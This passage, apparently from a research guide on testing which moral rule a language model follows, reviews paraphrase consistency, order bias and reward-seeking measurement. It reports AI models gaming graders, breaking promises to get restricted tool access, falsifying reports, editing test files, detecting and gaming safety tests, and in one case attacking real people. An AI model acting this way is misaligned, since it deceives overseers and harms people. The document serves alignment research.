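Researchers can check whether an edit changed what it was meant to change. In the funding email, Aditya and Gerson replaced the surveillance of people with surveillance of vehicles and asked Kimi to justify its changes to the text. Human-rights reasons disappeared, and ethical reasons in general fell from 84 to 26 percent of justifications. This is useful confirmation, though it relies on the model's own account. They couldn't explain the effect of another edit. In a version about displacing people for government infrastructure, a general statement that the operations were lawful cut warnings from 62 to 33 percent, but a more detailed statement citing particular laws cut them only to 46 percent.

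Some edits produce a case that makes no sense. In case D, a man late for lunch says the traffic took a thousand years. Changing "nobody believes it" to "his friend believes it" would turn D into a test of R2, but the model might answer as if the friend were a small child or the question were a trick. Conjoint researchers exclude such combinations in advance. For example, the immigration survey that Ham and colleagues reanalyzed never presented a doctor without at least two years of college. These exclusions make the features depend on each other, so a simple difference in averages no longer isolates one feature's effect, and the analysis has to correct for this.

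An odd setup can also change how a model interprets its task. In a third of the runs where Gemini had no advance warning and failed to comply, its reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. When Gemini was told to expect the message and comply, there were far fewer failures, but 89 percent of them included such speculation. A model's verdict about a puzzle may therefore be a poor guide to the rule it would follow in ordinary office work.

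A cause of a model's verdicts is hardest to notice when no test case varies it. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) points out that people who write moral test cases leave out most of what a real situation contains. They keep the details that obviously matter, describe them with loaded verbs such as "steal" or "lie", and drop details such as the weather and brand names. If a model's verdicts depend on something the writer left out, varying the remaining details will not reveal it.

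Aditya and Gerson nearly made this mistake. Removing the ethical content from the funding email had the largest effect of any single edit, cutting warnings from 65 to 35 percent, which suggests that the model objects to surveillance. They then kept the content and varied only the recipient. Kimi disclosed the problem 88 percent of the time to the company's board, 65 percent to new investors, 29 percent to a reporter, 23 percent to a regulator and 11 percent to landlords. A model that objected only to surveillance should have been at least as willing to tell the regulator as the investors. "Warn people who stand to lose money" fits the pattern better, but most investigators would not have listed it as a candidate. Software can widen the search. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses an AI agent to propose edits and test each one over 30 responses. It traced one model's help in covertly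 bypassing a safety review to an instruction in the system prompt to be "direct, honest, and bold".

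## Does the verdict stay the same when the case is reworded?

A paraphrase test changes only the wording of a case, whereas a perturbation changes a feature of the case and may change the right verdict. R1 (no false statements), R2 (no causing false beliefs) and R3 (no causing harm) all concern what someone said and its effects, so rewording a case does not change the verdict any of them gives. If a model forbids the seller's lie about the brakes in one wording and allows it in another, its verdicts on that case either vary by chance or depend on the wording.

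### Writing a fair paraphrase

Most investigators have a language model write the paraphrases, because large tests take too long to rewrite by hand. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) did this for almost 54,000 questions and kept the answer options in their original order, so that only the wording of the question changed. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), the task, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring must also stay the same. Someone then has to check that the paraphrases keep the original meaning, because *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) warns that an apparent inconsistency may otherwise come from "meaning drift" in the paraphrase and not from the model.

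Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) ran one of the more careful tests in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Gemini 2.5 Flash edited the posts, and four other models judged them. Two reviewers read 100 of the edited posts and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict, but only 94 percent passed every check, including those for unintended changes and unnatural text.

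Cases about speech need extra care because the words a character says are part of the case. In case C, the host who didn't bake the cake says "I was in the kitchen all morning". An investigator can freely reword the descriptions of the guest and the cake, but if the remark becomes "I was reading in the kitchen all morning", it no longer misleads anyone, so R2's verdict changes. An investigator can check a paraphrase by applying each rival rule to both versions and keeping the paraphrase only if no rule's verdict changes.

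### A consistency score

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, devised a pair of measures that separate the effect of wording from chance. The investigator runs each of $K$ wordings many times. Let $p_k$ be the share of runs in which the model forbids the case in wording $k$, let $\bar p$ be the average of these shares, and let $h$ be the same entropy function as in the formula for expected information gain. Then

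$$U=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h(p_k), \qquad C=1-\big[h(\bar p)-U\big]$$

$U$ is the model's average uncertainty within a single wording, and $C$ is its consistency across wordings. The term in brackets is the expected information gain with wordings in place of rules. It measures how much knowing the wording would help someone predict the verdict.

Suppose three models judge case C in four wordings:

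| | Share of runs that forbid, by wording | Overall | $U$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model 2 | 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Model 3 | 90%, 90%, 90%, 10% | 70% | 0.47 | 0.59 |

Models 1 and 2 both forbid the remark half the time. Model 1's answers are evenly split on every wording, while Model 2 answers consistently on each wording but changes its verdict from one wording to another. With Model 3, the investigator should reread the fourth paraphrase, which may have changed the meaning.

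Running each wording only once would make Models 1 and 2 impossible to tell apart. Too few repeats also distort the score. With five runs of each of six wordings, a model that answers at random would get a $C$ of about 0.86 on average, because its rates would differ between wordings by chance. Refusals need separate treatment, because a model that always refuses would otherwise look perfectly stable. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) therefore leaves the variation undefined when a model refuses to answer.

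Scherrer and colleagues tested 28 models on 687 clear-cut scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, using six question forms. Several of the smallest models seemed unsure of the answers. The small OpenAI models were confident within each form but changed their answers between forms. The small Google and BigScience models were consistent across forms but unsure in all of them, so wording was a problem only for the OpenAI models.

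Wording still matters for more recent models. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) measured how often one of two answers to a question was correct and the other wrong, both when the wording stayed the same and when it changed. The answers disagreed more often with different wordings in 11 of 12 settings. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen-3 8B's answers disagreed 6.6 percent of the time with the same wording and 17.2 percent with different wordings.

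In the Reddit study, small edits such as changing the weather altered 7.5 percent of verdicts. Retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon, altered 24.3 percent. The small edits may have had some effect, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concluded that they had none beyond the models' ordinary variation, which they put at 8.3 percent. That figure counts a post if any of three identical runs gave a different verdict, while the other figures compare one run with the majority of three, and chance produces more mismatches when they are counted the first way. GPT-4.1 changed 7.3 percent of its verdicts after small edits, compared with 3.9 percent on identical runs. The effect of retelling is much too large for the difference in counting to matter.

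### Order, question form and language

Swapping the order of the answer options is the easiest change, and it has overturned published results. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the 2023 Moral Machine experiment on Llama 2. When they relabeled the two outcomes from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all the model's apparent preferences about whom to spare reversed. With the new labels, it almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. They also found that the original scenarios spread features such as age unevenly across the two labels, so a model that merely favored one label could appear to favor the young. Presenting every case in both orders prevents this.

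Asking a question in opposite forms, as in the deer dilemma, shows that a model leans toward one answer but not why. A model that answers "yes" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" may favor the word "yes", the option printed first, or the affirmative answer however it is worded. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) varied these factors independently in 1.35 million trials with 20 dilemmas and ten recent models, sometimes replacing "yes" and "no" with letters.

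On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had an apparent bias of 0.91 against "yes". Of this, 0.70 was a preference for the word "no" and 0.21 a preference for the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased in the yes/no format, at 0.08, but it favored the affirmative verdict by 0.42 in the letter format, so a test that only reversed yes/no questions would not have revealed this bias. Huang also let models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify the answers. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3 percent of them, so free text is a workable way to avoid the problem.

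The same experiment shows that a consistency score depends on the cases in the test. The biases were largest on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided and vanished where it clearly favored one option. GPT-5.4-mini was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no bias, which is good evidence of robustness. Gemini 3 Flash had a similar score but was close to undecided on only three, and Huang's analysis found that its score hid two large, opposing biases. An investigator should therefore measure consistency on contested cases, not only on easy ones like A and B.

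Translation is a more drastic rewording. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that verdicts differed systematically between languages, even though its translations largely preserved the meaning. But a model that reads a dilemma in Chinese usually reasons in Chinese too, so the language of either the dilemma or the reasoning could be the cause. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) also tested mismatched pairs, such as an English dilemma with Chinese reasoning. The language of the reasoning accounted for about twice as much of the variation as the language of the dilemma.

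### Irrelevant stories

A verdict should also stay the same when unrelated text is added to the case. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 60 "moral distractors": 30 very short stories and 30 pictures. Each set had ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant items. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from ordinary duties. They tested GPT-4.1 and three open-weight models with three or four billion parameters, and calculated the probability of each answer directly instead of sampling.

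On the ambiguous scenarios from Scherrer and colleagues, adding a story shifted the probability of an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. On the clear-cut scenarios, unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 about 30 points less likely to choose the decent action. But for every model, unpleasant stories lowered that probability by at most 9 points more than neutral stories did, so most of Llama's drop came from adding a story of any kind.

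Mood mattered much more when models judged other people's everyday behavior. The probability that Gemma 3 would call an action wrong was 48 points higher with unpleasant stories than with no story, and 53 points higher than with neutral ones. The effects had no consistent direction on long Reddit posts, and pictures had weaker effects than stories. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help.

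These are shifts in probability, which overstate how often the verdict changes. An answer whose probability falls from 95 to 75 percent is still the most likely answer. GPT-4.1 was also less affected than the small models, so the effect may be even weaker in the most capable models.

### Short and long answers

Most tests of a model's values use very short answers, while users often read several paragraphs. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values expressed in short and long answers by five families of models with seven to nine billion parameters. For the short answers, each model chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. Each action came with a list of the values it serves. From the model's choices, an algorithm designed to rank players in team games estimated how strongly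 the model preferred each of 301 values. For the long answers, the model had to give 5, 10 or 20 arguments, beginning with those based on the values it preferred most. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and a value ranked higher the earlier it appeared.

The two rankings correlated only weakly. Rankings from 10 and 20 arguments matched each other better than either matched rankings from 5. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions or human preferences modestly improved the agreement between short and long answers.

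Part of the mismatch may be measurement error. Psychologists call agreement between different wordings of a test parallel-forms reliability, and unreliable tests can't correlate strongly with anything. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40, whose scores can't correlate above $\sqrt{0.40}$, or 0.63, with even a perfectly measured trait. One of the models, OLMo, ranked values quite differently when it wrote its long answers a second time. The two methods also measure different things, since the argument a model puts first may not be the one it would base its choice on. The mismatch is still a good reason not to assume that a rule inferred from one-word verdicts also applies when the model writes a page of advice.

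### Different rules, equal consistency

Suppose a model gives the same verdict on case C in a hundred wordings. The model may be following R1 if it always allows the host's remark, or R2 if it always forbids the remark. The consistency score $C$ is 1 either way. Perfect consistency is equally probable under both rules, so by Bayes' theorem it doesn't change their relative probabilities.

A model that forbids everything also gets a perfect score. So does a model that forbids any description containing the word "lie", as long as the paraphrases all keep the word or all lack it. Paraphrases should therefore replace the words that a crude rule might depend on.

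Consistency still matters, because a contested case reveals less about a model whose verdicts often depart from its rule.

A model can also be accurate without being consistent. *VALCON* (2026) has a model write text meant to express a particular value, then judge that text without the original context. One Qwen3 model scored 94 percent on a test of correct value judgments but only 71 percent on consistency between the value its text was meant to express and its later judgment of that text.

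### Decisive but pliable

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, found that training can make a model more consistent without making its judgments better. They wanted to improve moral judgment by rewarding good arguments, and for this they needed dilemmas that left no room for compromise. A large Gemma model extracted 185 candidates from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Pride and Prejudice*. It translated each into logic as a premise $P$ and two duties, $D_1$ and $D_2$. Z3, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then checked three conditions:

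- $P$ and $D_1$ can be true together.
- $P$ and $D_2$ can be true together.
- $P$, $D_1$ and $D_2$ can't all be true together.

In other words, the character can fulfill either duty but not both. Of the 185 candidates, 156 passed.

For example, $P$ might state that a child is starving and there is no legal way to get food. $D_1$ requires stealing bread if the child is starving, and $D_2$ forbids stealing it. This encoding passes all three checks, but a small mistake can change the result. The sample that the researchers gave the extracting model also states in $P$ that someone has stolen the bread, which makes $D_2$ impossible to satisfy from the start, so the sample would fail the second check. The solver also can't check whether the encoding matches the novel, and it treats both duties as absolute, so it can't represent the idea that feeding a child might outweigh a law against theft.

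The researchers paired each dilemma with five ethical frameworks, which made 780 prompts. For each prompt, a smaller Gemma 4 model wrote eight arguments. The same model then judged every pair of arguments in both orders, and a preference that reversed with the order counted as a tie. Reinforcement learning rewarded the arguments that did best in these comparisons, with a penalty for length. After two passes through the prompts, the model used "must" and "should" far more often. The researchers then tested it on dilemmas, requests for advice and fables that were not in the training set.

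| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (ambiguous scenarios) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model gave firmer verdicts, and swapping the options changed them less than half as often as before. But it sided with the narrator about as often, accepted the user's framing slightly more often and did slightly worse on fables. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to reach them from whatever premises the prompt supplies, but they did not test this explanation.

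The training did not reduce the model's sensitivity to order in general. When the model judged pairs of arguments written by people, swapping their order reversed its preference 38.5 percent of the time, up from 29.9 percent.

The losses are small, and they come from one small model. The absolute rates are also uncertain. When a larger Gemma model scored the same answers, the original model's rate of accepting the user's framing was 54 percent instead of 5, though the rate still rose after training. The measure of better judgment also depends on the tests, since each fable has a single official moral. The general pattern is more certain, because two variants of the training produced similar gains in consistency, and both led to answers that favored the narrator more often than the main version's did.

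The table also shows why the kind of rewording matters. A model whose rule was "side with whoever is telling the story" could pass every test that swaps the options, and would fail only when someone retold the conflict from the other side.

### When the wording is part of the case

One objection to the paraphrase test is that people choose their words for reasons, and a good judge pays attention to those choices. In one of the Reddit posts, a man questions his girlfriend's request for tea because caffeine makes her anxious, then asks whether he was wrong. Three of four models blamed no one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four then blamed him. The events are the same in both versions, but the new sentence is evidence of his attitude, and a person might reasonably judge him more harshly for it. The researchers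 classed this edit as persuasion, not rewording, but they accept that even retelling a story in the third person can change how deliberate an act seems.

Shaw and colleagues also say that moral irrelevance is subjective and depends on context. In one case, after reading about an untidy roommate, Qwen3 considered in its written reasoning whether the experience had put the user in a bad mood that would affect the decision. It seems to have been predicting what a person would do, which is reasonable but isn't what it was asked. If so, its verdict shifted because it misread the task, and the shift isn't evidence of a moral rule about mess.

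The objection is right that a changed verdict need not be a mistake, but the change can still be evidence that the model isn't following a particular rule. R1 gives the same verdict on a false statement no matter who narrates the story, so a model whose verdict reliably changes with the narrator isn't following R1 alone, even if the narrator should matter.

The direction of the changes helps to tell noise from a rule. In the Reddit study, small edits moved verdicts in opposite directions about equally often, as would be expected by chance. Retelling moved verdicts away from blaming one person and toward blaming everyone or no one. An investigator who finds such a pattern can add a rule about the narrator to the candidates and test it like the others.

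## Is the model following the norm or doing what it thinks will be approved?

The candidate rule "do whatever the grader rewards" is much harder to test than the rest. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training or testing. Whenever it rewards what the developers intended, the grader rule gives the same verdicts as the intended rule. In case C, a host misleads a guest about who baked a cake. A model that follows the grader rule will forbid the remark if it believes the grader penalizes deception, and allow it if it believes the grader penalizes only false statements. The rule can therefore give the same verdicts as R1 (no false statements), R2 (no causing false beliefs) or R3 (no causing harm), so an investigator can't fill in the rule's column in the table of verdicts without knowing what the model believes about the grader.

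*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, the scoring system of a test, or a monitor that watches a deployed model. A model can earn high rewards without being reward-seeking. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race, but it had no concept of a grader.

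Adding contested cases to the training data helped in CoinRun but may not help here. The grader scores those cases too, so a model that correctly predicts what the grader will approve will do well on them. If the grader makes mistakes, training favors predicting the grader's approval over following the intended norm.

### Why a conflict in the prompt may not work

The obvious test is to give the model a prompt where the grader rewards something other than what the user asked for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) describes a prompt in which a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata shows that a grader rewards even numbers. Given this prompt, a checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 (a copy of the model saved partway through training) reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4.

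That answer is good evidence for the grader rule, but an odd number would have been weaker evidence against it. A capable model may recognize the conflict as a test and conclude that the real evaluator wants it to obey the user. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues reproduce, a model decided to side with users because graders would reward that. In another, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code in the style the user preferred. Højmark and colleagues chose these transcripts as illustrations, so the transcripts don't show how often this happens.

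The effect on a diagnosis can be large. Suppose an investigator considers R2 and the grader rule equally likely, and the model's verdict departs from its rule 10 percent of the time. Let $s$ be the probability that the model believes the grader rewards forbidding the host's remark. Then

$$P(\text{forbid}\mid\text{grader rule})=0.9\,s+0.1\,(1-s)$$

If $s$ is 0.1, a "forbid" answer raises the probability of R2 from 0.5 to 0.83. The same answer raises it to 0.64 if $s$ is 0.5, and to only 0.52 if $s$ is 0.9. So a contested case that makes the evaluator's preference obvious barely helps distinguish these two rules.

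### Changing what the model believes

Højmark and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, therefore changed the model's beliefs before giving it the test. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. The test prompt then doesn't need to mention the claim, so it gives the model less reason to doubt it or to suspect a trap. The procedure has five steps:

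1. The researchers write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true.
2. A language model breaks the description down into separate facts.
3. The same language model expands the facts into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers.
4. The researchers fine-tune the tested model to predict the text of these documents, as in pretraining.
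5. They give it ordinary tasks and record what it does.

The documents describe what a grader rewards but never show an AI model responding to those rewards, because the tested model might just copy the response. The documents about dispatchers in the Charter and Coin experiment did not have this restriction because they were meant to teach a rule.

Most of the tests used choices of coding style that have no right answer, such as whether to build a Python list with a one-line "comprehension" or a loop that takes several lines. Suppose a model reads that the grader rewards comprehensions and starts writing more of them. It may be following the grader rule, but there are two other explanations. One is salience, meaning that thousands of documents about comprehensions may make the model more likely to write them. The other, which Højmark and colleagues call belief transfer, is that the model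 may infer that users want comprehensions too and write them to serve the users.

Early experiments failed because of belief transfer. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was then given documents about a fictional European Union regulation that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must want its code to comply with the regulation, so it wrote comprehensions. Its behavior shifted by roughly the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the test couldn't identify which party the model had learned to please.

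### The grader gap

Their solution was to teach each model two opposed beliefs. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers a feature and another authority prefers its opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. Højmark and colleagues define the grader gap as

$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,\,D_{\text{not-}f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\text{not-}f},\,D_f)$$

Here $f$ is the feature, such as using a comprehension, and $\text{not-}f$ is its opposite, such as using a loop. $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other authority, which may be the users or the developer. The subscripts show what each prefers, so $(G_f,\,D_{\text{not-}f})$ is the copy that learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and the other authority prefers loops. $\text{rate}_f$ is the share of that copy's outputs that have the feature.

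A positive gap means the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap means it sides with the other authority. The effect of salience should largely cancel out, because both copies read equally long sets of documents about both styles. Belief transfer is much less likely, because the documents describe the other authority as wanting the opposite.

The same design could apply to the rules about speech. One copy would learn that the grader penalizes misleading remarks but users don't mind them, and the other would learn the reverse. The table shows how often four imaginary models would forbid the host's remark, again with a 10 percent departure rate.

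| What the model does | Grader penalizes misleading remarks, users accept them | Grader accepts them, users object | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 90% | 10% | +80 points |
| Follows users | 10% | 90% | −80 points |
| Follows R2 regardless of what anyone prefers | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Guesses, having failed to recall the documents | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The last two models have the same gap between their two rates, so an investigator also has to look at the rates themselves.

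### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of o3 from a reinforcement learning run meant to improve its capabilities, with no safety training. They used three features of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. They fine-tuned a separate copy for each combination of authority pair, feature and direction, making 36 copies of each checkpoint.

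On average over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever authority it was paired against. Pairs without the grader changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that the later checkpoint had just become more responsive to authorities in general. But on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the estimated probability that the grader had gained influence relative to users was only 0.17.

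In an honesty test called Broken Promises Coding, the model can finish a programming task only by using a restricted editing tool. To get the access it needs, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool.

| What the documents taught | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed | 24% | 9% |
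| **Grader gap** | 16 points | 78 points |

*Share of about 300 runs in which the model broke its promise.*

In one run, the late checkpoint recalled from the documents that the leadership considered any broken commitment a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests on the code, made the promise and used the tool anyway. A second test, in which the model faces penalties unless it falsifies regulatory reports, also produced a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late one.

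The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87 percent of the time before it read any documents, so the belief about task completion did not make it dishonest. Most of the gap between the two copies arose because the other copy became far more honest once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its original rate, probably because both discuss honesty at length. Either copy's rate is therefore a poor estimate of how the original model behaves, and the difference between copies is more informative.

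The late checkpoint was also better at recalling the documents, which could widen the gap by itself. Højmark and colleagues compared the runs with the longest reasoning on ten of the coding tests and found that about 1 percent mentioned the documents' claims at the early checkpoint and 11 percent at the late one. When they counted only runs in which the model recalled the preferences correctly, the style gap still grew, with an estimated probability of at least 0.997 for each pairing with the grader. But this left at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's runs on each of those ten tests. The gap might also grow because a model that is better at programming associates code more closely with graders than with users or executives. Højmark and colleagues suggest checking this by pitting the grader against Python's official style guide, but had not yet done so.

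### Testing the method on models with known preferences

A new measurement needs testing on models whose rule the investigator already knows. Højmark and colleagues made three such models from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, one each for users, the grader and the leadership. For each model, they had gpt-oss-120b act on behalf of that authority in tasks where satisfying each one required different actions, and kept the runs in which it succeeded. They then rewrote the reasoning in those runs so that pleasing the authority looked like the model's own aim, and fine-tuned a copy of gpt-oss-120b on the results.

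On short Python tasks, the gaps favored the authority each of the three models was trained to please. The grader-pleasing model, for example, favored the grader over users by 81 points. On the other three coding tests, however, the user-pleasing model's average gap slightly favored the grader over users. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model itself. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader, and training did move the gap toward users on every test. They also think the user-pleasing model learned its preference least firmly. It named users as its priority in 82 percent of direct questions, while the grader-pleasing model named the grader in 99 percent and the leadership-pleasing model named leadership in 94 percent.

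Its actions are harder to explain that way. In new conflicts of the kind used in training, it sided with users 72 percent of the time, and the other two models sided with their own authorities 67 and 70 percent of the time. The method therefore looks more reliable for detecting a change between two versions of a model than for identifying which authority a single model puts first.

Two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, provided a more independent check. Redwood had trained them with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, rewarding any solution that passed the automatic tests, and both learned to exploit this by editing the test files. The average grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. It rose from 2 to 15 points for the model based on Kimi K2.5, which fits Redwood's impression that this model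 had absorbed the training less strongly. The documents never mentioned editing test files, and a narrow habit of editing them wouldn't explain why these models adopted the grader's taste in Python style.

### What the gap leaves open

A model may seek approval for its own sake, or as a means to another goal, such as avoiding retraining that would change it. Both adjust to the grader as long as the grader has power over them, so both produce a positive gap. Once the grader loses that power, a model that sought approval only as a means would have no reason to keep complying. To tell the two apart, an investigator would have to change another of the model's beliefs, for example by teaching it that nobody will ever use the score.

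The method also changes the model it measures. After reading the documents, the three models with known preferences took their authority's side in only 37 to 46 percent of conflicts, down from about 70 percent. Redwood's gpt-oss model's rate of editing test files fell to 2 percent, the same as the unmodified model's. It still cheated in another way, getting an impossible test to pass in 39 percent of runs, compared with 16 percent for the unmodified model. These models' dispositions remained strong enough to detect, but the fine-tuning might erase a weaker one.

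On an unfamiliar model, a gap of zero might also mean only that the documents didn't suit it, because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training settings extensively before the method worked reliably. The gap also compares only the authorities the investigator chose. OpenAI's published specification, for example, might influence o3 more than the grader, the users or the leadership does.

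### When a contested case looks like a test

Contested cases are unusual by design, which makes them easy to recognize as tests. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recalled that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first model he saw remark, unprompted, on being tested, in perhaps 1 or 2 percent of cases. *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that during o3's capabilities training, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although the training included no such tests. On capabilities tests, the share stayed at zero.

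The problem extends beyond one company. Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

A low rate of such remarks isn't necessarily reassuring. The news site Forkast reported in 2026 that Apollo Research had found them in 16 percent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43 percent for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The newer model may suspect tests less often, or it may write its suspicions down less often. Schoen and Nitishinskaya faced the same ambiguity in the test about falsified reports. Between the late capabilities checkpoint and the released o3, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of runs and misconduct from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. They couldn't tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for the intended reasons or had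 stopped writing about graders. Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful in general. Tests of models before release indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

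Recognizing a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what the test was about. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. A contested case can therefore make a model look worse than it is, for example if the model correctly spots an alignment test but assumes the test rewards obeying every instruction.

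A quick experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) seems to contradict this. In a test that tempts models to cheat, adding one line to the prompt cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. The previous version, Fable 5.1, only went from 57 to 53 percent. But the line described the environment as part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour", so it also hinted at what the test was for. The two results are compatible if models respond mainly to what they think an evaluator is looking for.

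That response resembles the grader rule but doesn't prove that a model follows it. A model that wanted to help its user could also treat a test's purpose as information about what the user wants, which is belief transfer again. There is also little evidence on how much test awareness affects the most capable models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic's investigation linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether test awareness made those choices better or worse.

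One response is to make the cases more realistic. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* simulates a new model's deployment using real conversations with identifying details removed. This should make the model less likely to suspect a test, but ordinary conversations seldom contain a case where R1, R2 and R3 imply different answers. Adding one may make the conversation look artificial again.

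Another approach is to assume that the model will suspect a test and vary what it thinks the test is for. The investigator could present case C with no stated purpose, then as a test of honesty, and then as a test of tact. If the model forbids the host's remark every time, R2 becomes more plausible and the grader rule less plausible, though a model that distrusts the stated purposes could produce the same pattern. Contrastive fine-tuning gives stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the model believing the stated purpose.

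Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity test, tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In simulated replays, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the scene as a simulation. A model that follows "do not harm people unless they are simulated" but accepts almost any reason for thinking they are simulated will end up harming real people.

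## Does the rule a model states match the rule its decisions follow?

Asking a model what rule it follows takes far less work than building contested cases, but the answer can be misleading. The two Dispatch models described the Charter about equally well, yet chose its crew at very different rates. An investigator therefore has to check the stated rule against the model's decisions.

The investigator first asks the model abstract questions, such as "Is it wrong to mislead someone with a true statement?", to find the rule it states. The investigator then presents concrete cases in separate conversations and infers the rule the model follows from its verdicts or actions. Separate conversations are needed because a model that has just stated a rule may stick to it for the next few answers.

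If a model states a precise rule, the investigator can test how well that rule predicts the model's verdicts. Suppose a model states R2, that it never causes false beliefs. If R2 predicts 60 percent of its verdicts on contested cases and R1 (no false statements) predicts 95 percent, the model follows something closer to R1 than to the rule it stated. Many models state only priorities, such as honesty over kindness. In that case, the investigator ranks the values once from the model's statements and once from its choices, then compares the rankings.

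### What people can say about their own principles

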